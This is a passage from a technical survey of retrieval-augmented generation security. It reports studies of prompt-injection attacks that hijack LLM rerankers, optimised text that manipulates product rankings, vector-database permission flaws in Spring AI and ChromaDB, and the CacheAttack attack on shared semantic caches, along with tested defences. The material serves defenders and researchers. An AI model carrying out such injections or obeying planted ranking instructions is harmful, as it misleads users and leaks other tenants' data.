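Larger models were usually more vulnerable, and in the Gemma 3 family the success rate rose fairly steadily with size. The pattern was much less regular in Qwen3. Attacks that replaced the task succeeded in 99.9% of pairwise trials on the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a higher rate than on any larger one. Attacks that redefined the criterion succeeded in 75.3% of trials on that model but only 3.3% on the 1.7-billion-parameter version. A team therefore can't predict its exposure from a model's size.

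The clearest exception was Flan-T5, an older family of encoder-decoder models. Its encoder reads the whole input in both directions before its decoder writes the answer, whereas the other models tested are decoder-only and process text from left to right. The average attack success rate was 3.2% for the 0.8-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 3.3% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

The replication compares these averages with 50.0% for Qwen3-0.6B and 43.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, but this comparison understates the difference. The Flan-T5 averages exclude listwise ranking, where Flan-T5 gave no valid answers, while the Qwen3 averages include it. Over pairwise and setwise trials alone, the Qwen3 rates are about 70% and 56%.

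Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions reduces the influence of an instruction near the end of the prompt, or that Flan-T5's training on repairing damaged text helps it notice sentences that don't belong. They tested neither explanation, and because they studied only one encoder-decoder family, they can't separate the effect of its design from that of its training. The attack texts were also written for models that follow chat instructions. MonoT5 has a similar design and responded to planted words, so an attacker targeting Flan-T5 might do much better than 3%.

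Qian and colleagues reported that the attack works equally well at the beginning and end of a passage. In the replication, this was roughly true for pairwise ranking, except with Qwen3-32B, where the redefined criterion succeeded 95.4% of the time at the end of a passage and 57.9% at the beginning. In setwise ranking, placing the text at the end usually gave a higher success rate, often by 10 to 20 points. Success rates also tended to be higher in collections with short passages, where the instruction makes up more of the text. This matters for retrieval-augmented generation because chunking produces short passages.

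### Damage to the ranking

An attack with a high success rate on sets of four can still fail to put its passage first in a full ranking. In setwise ranking with a tree, the system compares a passage with the three below it, and a list of 100 takes up five levels. A planted passage that starts at the bottom must win four comparisons to reach first place. If it won each one independently 96% of the time, it would reach first place about 85% of the time, but with a 70% win rate it would do so only about 24% of the time.

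Yin and colleagues therefore also measured complete rankings. The models reranked 100 BM25 candidates per question setwise, and every candidate that assessors had graded irrelevant contained the attack text. The figures are nDCG@10 on the 2019 collection, averaged over the two kinds of hijacking.

| Ranker | No attack | Text at the beginning | Text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | | |
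| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.622 | 0.382 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.226 | 0.160 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.720 | 0.215 | 0.131 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.729 | 0.201 | 0.086 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.707 | 0.692 |

Models that ranked better without an attack lost more quality under attack. Across all 15 models, average quality fell by 55%, from 0.658 to 0.295. That average includes the two Flan-T5 models and Gemma 3 1B, whose score was so low without an attack that it could not fall much. For the other 12, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.23, less than half of BM25's score with no reranker.

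Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker is unlikely to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. They also added the attack text after BM25 had chosen the candidates, so it never had to survive retrieval. One planted passage would lower nDCG@10 much less, from 1 to 0.78 if it were ranked above ten equally relevant passages. But an attacker who wants one false answer to reach the generator needs only that one passage to rank highly.

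### Optimised text that reads naturally

A person can easily notice a planted instruction. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (October 2025), Xing, Li and colleagues tried to produce text that raises a product's rank but reads like part of its description. Their method, RAF, is one of the three gradient-based attacks that nearly all failed in the product-search pipeline.

RAF builds the added text one token at a time. At each position, gradients from the ranking model produce a shortlist of 512 tokens that seem likely to raise the product's rank and fit the preceding words. RAF then calculates both effects exactly for each token on the shortlist and picks one at random, favouring those with the best combined score. The weight on readability changes from token to token:

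readability weight = β × (maximum entropy − entropy) ÷ maximum entropy.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. With β set to 2, as in the experiments, the weight is 1.5 when entropy is a quarter of its maximum and 0.5 when it is three-quarters. RAF therefore mostly follows the description when it clearly calls for a particular word, and has more freedom to choose a word that helps the product's rank when many would fit.

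The test used lists of ten products in random order, so an unedited product should rank about 5.5 on average. With 30 added tokens, RAF's average rank was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the product category and which of four small open models did the ranking. The two older attacks, SRP and STS, often did worse than 5.5. Optimising for readability also seems to help the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, RAF reached an average rank of 3.69 when it optimised for both rank and readability, and 5.01 when it optimised only for rank.

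Text that Xing and colleagues tuned on Llama 3.1 8B transferred well to the three other open models. On GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected without an attack, although they describe the result as partial effectiveness. The method also tended to reuse the same phrases for different products, so a shop could look for phrases that recur across unrelated listings.

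*GEO-Bench* tested RAF with a ranking prompt that the attack hadn't seen during tuning. RAF raised targets by an average of about a quarter of a place in a list of ten and moved only 6% of them to first place. TAP, which tries its text on the deployed ranker, raised them by about 1.6 places and moved 24% to first. The RAF paper and *GEO-Bench* share an author, Xiyang Hu, so the weak result doesn't come from a rival team. Keeping the ranking prompt secret may therefore help against gradient-based text, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can submit listings and see how they rank.

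### Defences that researchers tested

Qian and colleagues propose keeping trusted instructions in a separate channel, training models on examples of the attacks, and looking for passages intended to manipulate the model, but they tested none of these defenses. The replication didn't test filters or prompt changes either, so its most useful result for defenders is the one for Flan-T5.

Nimase and colleagues tested a filter that asked a language model whether each listing contained text meant to influence a ranking system. They set the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 6% of the original listings. The filter caught every edit from SRP and STS and 55% of RAF's, and the gradient-based attacks kept none of their rank gain. TAP did much better. When a stronger model wrote TAP's text, the filter caught only 22% of the edits, and the attack kept about three-quarters of its gain. Adding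 a keyword filter reduced the share of the gain kept to a little under half, but the two filters together flagged about 10% of the original listings.

A threshold set on one catalogue may not suit another. When Nimase and colleagues chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of listings in four datasets, it flagged 43% of the original listings in the fifth. They also ranked every list in ten random orders and took the median position to reduce any advantage from list order. TAP still had a 24% success rate, so shuffling does little to counter the effect of the text itself.

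*SCI-Defense* compares three defences against persuasive text on 240 attacks, 105 of which had moved their product into the top three. The first defence rewrites every listing in neutral language before ranking. The second cuts every description to 500 characters. The third uses a language model to score each listing for persuasive techniques, such as guided reasoning towards a verdict, and moves flagged listings to the bottom after ranking.

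| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cutting to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Scoring and demoting | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

Scoring does the least harm to honest sellers, and it shows the platform which listing was demoted and why. It was weaker outside shopping, missing half of the reasoning-style attacks on web pages, and it almost never caught text that listed every possible use for a product. One of the study's authors lists an affiliation with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the method, so independent testing would be valuable.

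Moving a flagged listing to the bottom after ranking also doesn't restore the positions of any rivals its text pushed down, an effect *SCI-Defense* does not measure. Some of the attack texts criticise rival products by name, and a listwise reranker reads that criticism when it orders the rivals. Removing the listing before the reranker runs would avoid this.

### Whether to use an LLM reranker

A language model can considerably improve a difficult search. On the reasoning-heavy BRIGHT benchmark, El Assadi and colleagues got most of the gain with a cheaper model, which cost $10 instead of $30 for the whole benchmark. The potential gain is smaller in ordinary web search. The best undefended ranker in the replication, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.746 on the 2019 collection. On the same collection, Abdallah and colleagues, also reranking BM25's top 100, measured 0.728 for RankT5-large, which scores each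 passage separately. They also found that LLM rerankers' lead on familiar benchmarks did not hold consistently on questions newer than the models' training data.

Qwen3-14B scores about 0.018 higher than RankT5-large on an ordinary question, but its score averages 0.193 under the replication's attack. If RankT5-large were unaffected, it would outperform Qwen3-14B on average once about 3% of questions met such an attack. The attack is a worst case and the two scores come from different studies, so the exact threshold matters less than how small it is. The calculation also treats every loss of quality as equally harmful, although a planted answer about medication does more harm than a poor list of products.

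Resistant models can be efficient. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) finds that Flan-T5-large, when asked for a yes or no on each passage, gave the most ranking quality per unit of computation of all the methods tested. It is also one of the two models that resisted the planted instructions, although the replication had it compare pairs and sets of passages rather than judge each one separately.

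As with corpus poisoning, the risk depends mostly on who can add text to the collection. If only trusted editors can, an LLM reranker's better ranking comes with little added risk. If the system reads public web pages, sellers' listings or incoming email, the reranker may move an attacker's passage from below the cutoff to the top of the prompt.

A system could use a cross-encoder to choose the k passages and a language model only to order them. A planted instruction could still move its passage up the prompt, but it couldn't bring in a passage that the cross-encoder had left out. The language model also couldn't recover good passages that the cross-encoder had ranked too low, and recovering them is much of its value on difficult questions. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

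## Permission filters in vector databases: Spring AI and ChromaDB

Nearly all the attacks described so far require adding text or vectors to the collection. A permission filter can also fail when every document is genuine, because a request changes the filter's rule or bypasses the filter entirely. In 2026, researchers reported both failures in widely used software. Spring AI let text from a request change an application's filter, and ChromaDB fetched data without checking which customer owned it.

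### How a metadata filter separates users

A vector database stores labels, called metadata, alongside each chunk's vector. In the holiday example, the chunk with the five-day rule might carry the labels "tenant: Northfield" and "audience: all staff", while the draft redundancy plan might carry "tenant: Northfield" and "audience: HR managers". When the employee asks her question, the application sends the database the question's vector and the condition that the tenant must be Northfield and the audience must be one she belongs to. The database returns the nearest chunks that meet this condition.

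The labels are copies of permissions that are usually stored elsewhere, such as in a document-management system. If someone restricts a page there, the index keeps the old label until the application updates it, so the filter still lets readers who have lost access retrieve the page. The filter also depends on how the application writes the condition, and the flaw in Spring AI was in that step.

### CVE-2026-22729: values that rewrite the rule

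Spring AI is a framework for adding AI features to Java applications. A developer writes a filter once, and a converter translates it into the query language of whichever database the application uses. On 17 March 2026, Spring's maintainers disclosed a flaw in the code that these converters share, in *CVE-2026-22729* (2026). (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported vulnerability.) The code inserted users' values, without escaping them, into queries written in JSONPath, a language for selecting data from structured records.

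Queries usually mark the beginning and end of a piece of text with quotation marks. If the text itself contains an unescaped quotation mark, the database treats it as the end of the text and reads whatever follows as part of the query. Escaping marks such characters as ordinary text. Without it, a logged-in user can submit a department name that closes the quotation early and adds an OR condition that every document meets, so the database runs a valid filter that excludes nothing.

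This can happen even if the application takes the tenant from the user's signed-in session. Suppose the filter requires the session's tenant and a category that the user picks from a menu. Escaping ensures that the user can change only the category, but without it, text in the category field can add an alternative condition that cancels both requirements, even though the tenant rule is still in the query.

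The flaw affected applications that used the converter to separate tenants, enforce roles or restrict documents by their metadata. Spring fixed it in versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3. *CVE-2026-22729 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies the flaw as expression-language injection, which is similar to SQL injection.

### An assistant two weeks from launch

On the same day, Spring (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-22730, a similar flaw in the converter for the MariaDB database that also let attackers run their own SQL commands. The security firm SecureLayer7 had reported both flaws. Its *CVE-2026-22730 SQL Injection in Spring AI's MariaDB Vector Store* (2026) describes finding the MariaDB flaw while reviewing a financial firm's internal assistant, which answered questions from policy and compliance documents and was two weeks from launch.

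The firm relied entirely on metadata filters. An HR analyst should have been able to retrieve only documents labeled HR, but neither the database nor the application checked this a second time. SecureLayer7's researchers used a code-analysis tool to trace the department value from the web request to the database query and found that the code never escaped it. They then built a small copy of the system with three documents. An ordinary request returned one document, while an altered request returned all three, including a confidential finance budget. The same alteration, applied to the delete function, emptied the store.

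A user might never notice such a leak, because the language model uses the finance document in a fluent answer and no error message appears. The analyst could repeat confidential figures without knowing that she was not authorized to see them.

The test application also copied the department from the web request, which escaping would not fix. An analyst could have named the finance department and received its budget even with a perfectly escaped filter. SecureLayer7 says the customer's code followed exactly this pattern, and the customer had no other check. Upgrading Spring AI would therefore probably not have been enough, and the customer would also have had to take the department from the analyst's session.

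SecureLayer7 offers a plausible reason why earlier reviewers missed the flaw. The query already used placeholders for the question's vector and the distance limit. The database inserts a placeholder's value after it has read the query's structure, so the value can't change that structure. A reviewer who saw the placeholders could easily assume the whole query was safe, even though the filter didn't use one.

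The converter could have written a placeholder for each value in the filter and passed the values separately, which is the usual defence against SQL injection. SecureLayer7 also argues that the filter had to be plain text because a placeholder can hold a value but not a whole condition, but this doesn't rule out placeholders for the values inside the condition. Spring's fix escapes the values instead, and requires every converter to define its own handling of values so that a new one can't inherit an unsafe default. SecureLayer7 submitted its report on 31 December 2025, 76 days before the fixed versions came out.

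### What recurred after the first fix

Nine days after that release, Spring disclosed more flaws of the same kind. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) describes the most serious, which involved the filter's key, the name of the field to compare, such as "department". SimpleVectorStore, one of Spring AI's stores, placed the key in an expression that Spring evaluates, so a user who could supply a key could run code on the server. The flaw was present in 1.0.4 and 1.1.3, the versions that had just fixed the earlier flaws.

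Spring reported flaws in two more stores that day. According to Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (2026), the Redis converter inserted filter values directly into the query. Spring's *CVE-2026-22743* (2026) explains that the Neo4j converter removed double quotation marks from keys but left backticks, which mark the end of a name in Neo4j's query language.

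The security company Tenable sent Spring another report on 31 March. Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026) covers the stores for PostgreSQL (through its vector extension, pgvector), Oracle and Couchbase. Escaping was hard to get right for PostgreSQL because Spring AI wrote the filter in JSONPath and then placed it inside an SQL query, so each value had to be safe in both languages. The converter escaped values for JSON, where a single quotation mark has no special meaning, but in SQL that mark ends the quoted text.

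Tenable's test database held five documents belonging to three tenants. A normal request returned one tenant's two documents, an altered request returned all five, and an altered deletion request removed everything. Developers who used Spring AI's own filter builder were as exposed as those who wrote the filter text themselves. Tenable lists 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 as the fixed versions and 27 April as Spring's publication date. These details match Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), which covers unescaped keys and values in several converters.

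Other inputs had the same weakness. Spring AI can store past chat messages in a vector store and fetch them with a filter on the conversation's ID. Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) describes how a user able to supply that ID could retrieve other people's chat histories, including any passwords in them. Spring (2026) also lists an SQL injection through document IDs in the CosmosDB store, and Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) covers a similar flaw in how the Milvus store deletes documents.

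| Disclosed in 2026 | CVE number | Component | Input that could alter the query | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | CVE-2026-22729 | Shared converter code | Filter values | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
| 17 March | CVE-2026-22730 | MariaDB | Filter values | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
| 26 March | CVE-2026-22738 | SimpleVectorStore | Filter keys | 1.0.5, 1.1.4 |
| 26 March | CVE-2026-22744 | Redis | Filter values | 1.0.5, 1.1.4 |
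| 27 April | CVE-2026-40967 | Several converters | Filter keys and values | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
| 27 April | CVE-2026-40966 | Chat memory | Conversation IDs | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
| 8 May | CVE-2026-41705 | Milvus | Document IDs | 1.0.7, 1.1.6 |

Another query injection followed in June. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Data Query Logic* (2026) lists it as fixed in Spring AI 1.0.9 and 1.1.8, and stack.watch's *Spring AI Vector Store ES/OpenSearch/GemFire Query Injection v1.0.0-1.1.x (fixed 1.1.8)* lists the affected stores as Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire. A team that upgraded in March could still have been exposed three months later, depending on its database and on which parts of a request reached the query.

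Each database has its own special characters, so a correct rule in one converter didn't protect the others. The March fix made each converter define how it handles values, but it couldn't ensure that every definition was correct, and it left out keys and IDs. Developers may also treat an ID or a field name as a harmless internal detail even when it comes from the user's browser. Placeholders would handle values and IDs wherever the database supports them. They generally can't replace a field name, so the application should accept only names from a fixed list.

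The number of advisories isn't evidence that Spring AI is less safe than its rivals, since a first discovery usually prompts researchers to search the same code for more flaws. There is also little evidence of attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of the MariaDB flaw on 18 March, in an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2026). That was one day after disclosure, so it doesn't rule out later attacks.

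### ChromaDB: lookups that never checked the tenant

In the Spring AI cases, the database applied a rule that a user had altered, but in ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, some lookups applied no tenant rule. A ChromaDB server can hold several tenants, each with its own databases, which contain collections of chunks. Every collection has a unique ID, a long software-generated string.

The AI-security company HiddenLayer published four advisories about ChromaDB on 12 June 2026. One of them, *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), covers CVE-2026-45830. When a request looks up a collection by name, ChromaDB checks the tenant and the database, because two tenants may use the same name. When a request gives the ID, the Python code skips both checks. The ID is enough to find the collection, so filtering by database is unnecessary, according to a comment in the code.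 But the tenant check also established whether the user had any right to the collection.

Every operation on stored data uses this lookup, so any logged-in user with a collection's ID can read, change or delete its contents, whichever tenant owns it. The flaw dates from version 0.4.17. A separate advisory with the same title, HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), covers CVE-2026-8828, the equivalent flaw in the parts of ChromaDB written in Rust. One version of the Rust lookup ignores the database name it receives, and another doesn't filter by tenant in its query. Based on the source code, HiddenLayer identifies the second as the version behind Chroma Cloud, Chroma's hosted service. The advisory describes no test against the live service, which could have another check in front of the database.

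ChromaDB also has an older API, called V1. According to HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-45832, all V1 routes that work on collections pass an empty tenant and an empty database to the permission check. Installing a stricter check doesn't help on these routes because it has no tenant to examine, and operators can't turn V1 off.

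HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes CVE-2026-45831, a flaw in ChromaDB's role system. An operator can let one user read and another write, but the code checks only whether a user may read, not which data they may read. Operators might expect each permission to apply only to that user's tenant. According to a comment in the code, this component doesn't support permissions for individual resources. However, it is ChromaDB's only built-in role system, and HiddenLayer found it in all the examples in the official documentation.

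Because the flaws overlap, fixing one of them doesn't restore the separation between tenants. Suppose an operator replaces the role system with one that compares the user's tenant with the tenant in the request. The V1 routes still supply no tenant. On other routes, a user can name her own tenant together with the ID of someone else's collection. The new role system approves the request because the tenants match, but the lookup fetches the collection by ID alone. To keep tenants separate, the lookup has to check that the collection belongs to the user's tenant, and every route has to pass the tenant to the lookup.

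An attacker needs an account and a valid collection ID. Such IDs are usually random and too long to guess. But developers don't generally treat them as passwords, so they can end up in logs, web addresses, error messages or a former employee's notes. The role flaw might also reveal them, since a user with permission to list collections could request another tenant's list.

HiddenLayer rates all four flaws 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* lists two scores for the V1 flaw: 8.1 from Red Hat and 8.8 from the NVD, which also counts the risk that an attacker makes the data unavailable. According to Red Hat, the flaw doesn't let anyone run code on the server, and its own AI products include the affected version but don't run the ChromaDB server by default. Red Hat recommends using a firewall to admit only trusted clients.

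A firewall works well if the only client is a company's own application, which then decides which collection each user may search. The application must never accept a collection ID from the user's browser, though, because users could then choose the collection themselves. If tenants connect to ChromaDB directly, a firewall has to let them in and can't stop them from reading one another's data. A separate server for each tenant would be safer.

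HiddenLayer first reported the problems to ChromaDB's developers on 17 February and tried again through other addresses, an industry security group and social media until 16 April, but received no reply. Snyk's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* (2026) stated in June that no fixed version existed, and OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026) lists versions up to 1.5.9 as affected and no version as fixed. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45831 (GCVE-0-2026-45831)* (2026), which covers the role flaw, includes a CISA assessment from the day of publication that records no known exploitation.

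### Filtering before or after the search

Even a filter that nobody can alter works badly if it runs after retrieval. Suppose an employee may read 1% of a company's documents, and her permissions are unrelated to relevance. If the retriever returns its ten best chunks and the application then removes those she may not read, an average of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 chunks remain. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so about nine in ten questions return no chunks, even when she has access to a good answer.

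Retrieving more chunks helps, but the application would need 500 candidates to keep five on average, and about 915 to have a 95% chance of keeping at least five. Post-filtering discards fewer chunks when people mostly ask about their own team's documents, because they are allowed to read many of the best matches. It discards more when they ask about something confidential, because the filter removes the nearest chunks.

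With pre-filtering, only permitted chunks compete for the ten places in the result. The employee may read 20,000 of the two million chunks, few enough for a computer to compare her question with all of them quickly. Larger permitted sets usually need an approximate index, which saves time by examining only part of the collection. If the database checks permission only on the candidates that such an index returns, the result can again be too short.

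Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) measured the difference in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, using 3,600 medical documents divided equally among nine access policies. Without a filter, every question returned at least one forbidden chunk, and about 86% of the chunks in the top ten were forbidden. The figure would have been 89% if permission had been unrelated to relevance, so the assumption in the worked example was nearly true here. The search found 28% of the relevant permitted material without a filter and 44% with a pre-filter. Post-filtering the same ten results would have left that share at 28%, because removing forbidden chunks doesn't bring in permitted ones.

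If the application checks permission after reranking, the reranker has already processed everything that the filter later removes. This matters most when an outside company runs the reranker, because confidential text then leaves the organisation and may remain in that company's logs. If the reranker is a language model, an instruction in another tenant's document can also change the order of the passages the employee is allowed to see, and that change remains after the filter removes the document.

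### Row-level security

A pre-filter normally depends on the application to add the right condition to every query. With row-level security, which PostgreSQL and some other databases offer, an administrator attaches the permission rule to the table, and the database applies it to every query on that table. Queries then return only permitted rows, even if a developer forgets the condition or text rewrites the application's filter. Such a policy would have limited the leak in Tenable's PostgreSQL test to one tenant's documents.

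In PostgreSQL, row-level security policies don't restrict administrators or, by default, the account that owns the table, which applications often use. Many applications also connect through one shared account for all users and set a variable at the start of each request to identify the user. If the application doesn't reset it, the next user may get the previous user's rights. An attacker who can run arbitrary SQL may also be able to change the variable. Separate database accounts for each tenant would remove that risk but require more administration.

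The table compares the arrangements for the employee who may read 1% of documents, with ten results retrieved.

| Where the check runs | Does the reranker see forbidden text? | Permitted results | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the application, after reranking | Yes | 0.1 on average | A bug or a path that skips the check |
| In the application, before reranking | No | 0.1 on average | A bug or a path that skips the check |
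| As a condition in the search query | No | Up to 10 | A missing or rewritten condition |
| As a row-level policy in the database | No | Up to 10 | The wrong user identity, or a privileged account |

None of these checks covers text that an application has stored outside the database, such as answers in a cache that several users share.

### A simulated comparison

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) provides some evidence for filtering in the database. Its May 2026 simulation compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. One imitated a split system, which searches the vectors first and then looks up permissions in a separate table. The other kept vectors and permissions in one PostgreSQL table and searched them with a single query. In 1,000 queries, the split design leaked another tenant's documents 0.2% of the time and the single-query design never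 did.

The 0.2% is two queries, both caused by filter bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri simulated, so it reflects how many bugs they built in rather than how often real applications leak. The difference between two leaks and none could also easily be due to chance, since a system with a true leakage rate of 0.3% would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about 5% of the time.

Budigi and Sirigiri attribute the 0% to row-level filtering by the database, which they say no developer can forget. But the query they print has an ordinary tenant condition that the application must write, not a row-level security policy. A developer could omit that condition, or let a user's text alter it as in Spring AI. Budigi and Sirigiri report no test of the single-query design with such a bug. Their comparison supports putting the check and the search in one place, but it doesn't measure how much protection a real policy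 would add.

The single query was also faster when it had conditions to apply. Searches limited to one tenant and one category took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, against 1.77 in the split design, and searches limited by date took 0.75 against 9.63. Without conditions, the two designs were equally fast. Security and speed therefore don't have to conflict, but Budigi and Sirigiri don't report how many results each query returned or how many of the best permitted documents it missed. These figures could matter because pgvector, the PostgreSQL extension they used, applies conditions after scanning its approximate index. At the default setting, the scan yields about 40 candidates. If a tenant owns one document in 20, only two of those candidates are permitted on average, fewer than the query's limit of five, unless the database runs the query another way.

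The single table also lets an application change a document and its access label in one step, so a search never uses one change without the other. In the split design, Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the two updates. A gap that short hardly matters, but many real systems copy permissions on a schedule, so a person who has lost access can keep finding the documents until the next copy.

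### Letting a model decide who may read

Some teams ask a language model to judge whether a passage is suitable for a user, or to write the search filter from the user's question. A model can usefully turn "this year's travel policies" into conditions on date and category, but permission depends on a record of who may read a document, which the text often doesn't contain. For example, a confidential redundancy plan can become public without any change to its text.

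A model's errors also add up over many chunks. Suppose a model wrongly approves 1% of forbidden chunks and checks 50 chunks per question, nearly all of them forbidden. If its errors are independent, it approves at least one forbidden chunk on about 39% of questions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Comparing a chunk's label with the user's department doesn't produce random errors like these, although the result can still be wrong if the label is wrong.

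There is little direct evidence about using models to check permissions. The closest comes from a study covered in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies that tested protections for retrieval-augmented generation. The study used a model to screen incoming questions for attempts to extract personal data. The model blocked the attempts in English, but 7.5% succeeded in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. A permission rule based on labels would have given the same result in all three languages. Liu and colleagues also found that most studies test protections only against attackers who don't adapt, so published results for such screens are probably too favourable.

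A model that writes filters should therefore control only the conditions that affect relevance, while the application takes the permission condition from the user's session and adds it separately. The model's output needs the same escaping as text from the user, because the user can influence it through the wording of the question. Labels that a model assigns to documents carry a similar risk. Even correct labels help only if the search applies them, which is the difficulty with sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

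### Access control built into the embeddings

Another approach encodes the permission in the vectors. A trusted server transforms every embedding with a secret specific to its access policy and stores only the transformed vectors. When a user asks a question, the server transforms the question's vector with the secret for that user's policy. Documents under the same policy stay close to the question, and the rest end up far away, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour search returns permitted documents without a metadata filter. The company that hosts the database never receives the secrets.

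The transformation can be a rotation, which keeps the angles between vectors that it turns together. Two vectors that the server has rotated differently usually end up almost at right angles, because there are hundreds of dimensions. Some schemes also add an anchor, a few extra coordinates that every document under a policy shares. If s is the original similarity between a question and a document, and M is the anchor's size, the new similarity is

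(s + M²) ÷ (1 + M²)

when the policies match, and at most 1 ÷ (1 + M²) when they don't. Since s can't fall below −1, every permitted document outranks every forbidden one if M² is greater than 2. With M² at 4, for example, a permitted document scores at least 0.6 and a forbidden one at most 0.2.

Nouyep and colleagues tested three published mechanisms of this kind, and a combination of two of them, with three embedding models. None returned a forbidden document, and search quality matched that of the pre-filter. But every policy in the test had 400 documents, and the mathematics guarantees only that permitted documents rank above the others. A new tenant with three documents who requests ten results would receive seven that belong to other people, unless the application also rejects low-scoring results.

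An anchor that is too large can also break the search. One scheme's published code sets the anchor size, M, to a billion, which works with the distance measure its designers intended. When Nouyep and colleagues used it with cosine similarity, the more common choice, recall fell to 0.02. The formula divides every difference in similarity by 1 + M², leaving differences too small for the computer to represent. The search still kept the policies apart but could no longer rank good matches above bad ones.

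The mechanisms gave much less protection against someone who studies the vectors. In this test, the attacker had pairs of original and transformed embeddings from a policy he wasn't allowed to read, obtained with help from the company hosting the database. Between 200 and 400 pairs were enough to undo the transformation well enough that searches on the recovered vectors shared at least 80% of their top ten results with searches on the originals. He could also use such pairs to create a query that the database treated as coming from an authorised user. This took 500 to 1,800 pairs for the mechanisms with a separate secret transformation for each policy, and 200 to 300 for the one that applies the same rotation to all policies.

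Few attackers will have such pairs, and Nouyep and colleagues present the test as a measure of the protection that remains once someone has them. The host can learn which documents share a policy without any pairs. For every mechanism, standard clustering of the stored vectors recovered the division into policies almost perfectly, while clustering ordinary embeddings gave no information about it. A host could therefore see how many documents each policy covers and which ones belong together, but not what they contain.

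Nouyep and colleagues suggest preventing forged questions by having a trusted server authenticate each transformed question before it reaches the database. They also suggest changing the secrets regularly so that an attacker can't collect enough pairs under any one of them. The first measure brings back a permission check outside the embeddings, which these schemes were meant to make less necessary.

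## Cached answers that skip retrieval

A permission filter protects documents only when a search runs, and many applications save money by not searching every time. They store earlier answers in a semantic cache, which matches questions by meaning instead of exact wording, and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. AWS, Microsoft and Google all support this in their cloud services.

### What a hit leaves out

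The cache embeds each new question and finds the stored question with the closest vector. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the lookup is a hit and the cache returns the stored answer. On a miss, the system writes a new answer and stores it. Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby (2026), in *Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems*, describe such a cache in front of a RAG system. The application searches the documents only after a miss, so on a hit the retriever, filters, reranker and generator don't run.

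Suppose the holiday assistant has a shared cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90 (an invented figure). An HR manager asks whether employees who are made redundant can carry over unused holiday. The permission filter lets her read the draft redundancy plan, so her answer mentions it, and the cache stores that answer. An hour later, an ordinary employee asks what would happen to her unused holiday if she lost her job. Her question scores 0.93 against the manager's, so she receives the manager's answer and learns about the plan. If it had scored 0.88, it would have gone through the whole pipeline, and the filter would have removed the plan.

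A hit can also be wrong without revealing anything, because similar questions may need different answers. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed three sets of real prompts through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. The stored answer was valid for only 15.8% of hits on chatbot prompts, 14.2% on search queries and 53.3% on classification tasks. They counted a hit as valid only if the benchmark had put both prompts in the same group. That test may be too strict, but the errors are too common for grouping alone to explain them.

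### CacheAttack

An attacker can cause wrong hits deliberately. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) presents CacheAttack, an attack on caches that many users share. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send prompts and read the replies, but can't edit stored answers and doesn't know the embedding model or the threshold. The attacker sends a malicious request, and the cache stores the language model's answer. The attack works only if the cache then matches a victim's question to that request, although the two have different meanings.

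A small change in a text usually moves its embedding vector only a little, so an attacker can add text to his request and keep the changes that bring its vector closer to the victim's. This step-by-step search doesn't work against cryptographic hash functions, because changing one character scrambles the whole output. CacheAttack automates the search on a public embedding model and then tries the result on the real system. The attacker can tell whether it worked from the speed of the reply, since a stored answer arrives sooner than a new one.

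The main test used 50 factual questions as the victims' prompts, the open-source cache GPTCache with a threshold of 0.8, and Qwen3-8B as the language model. One version of the attack checks every candidate on the target system. It produced a hit for 86.9% of the victims' questions, and in 81.1% the reply carried out the attacker's instruction. The other version tests candidates on the attacker's own copy and contacts the target only to confirm a promising one. Its corresponding rates were slightly lower, at 83.1% and 77.1%, but it is more practical because it sends fewer suspicious requests and doesn't have to wait for failed entries to expire. The same malicious requests without the added text never matched. Against the caching services of AWS Bedrock and Azure, the second version had hit rates of 78.2% and 86.7%.

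The attack depends on how well text tuned on one embedding model works on another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured this with four small public models. The table gives the hit rate when the attacker tuned the text on the model the target cache uses, and on the best and worst of the other three.

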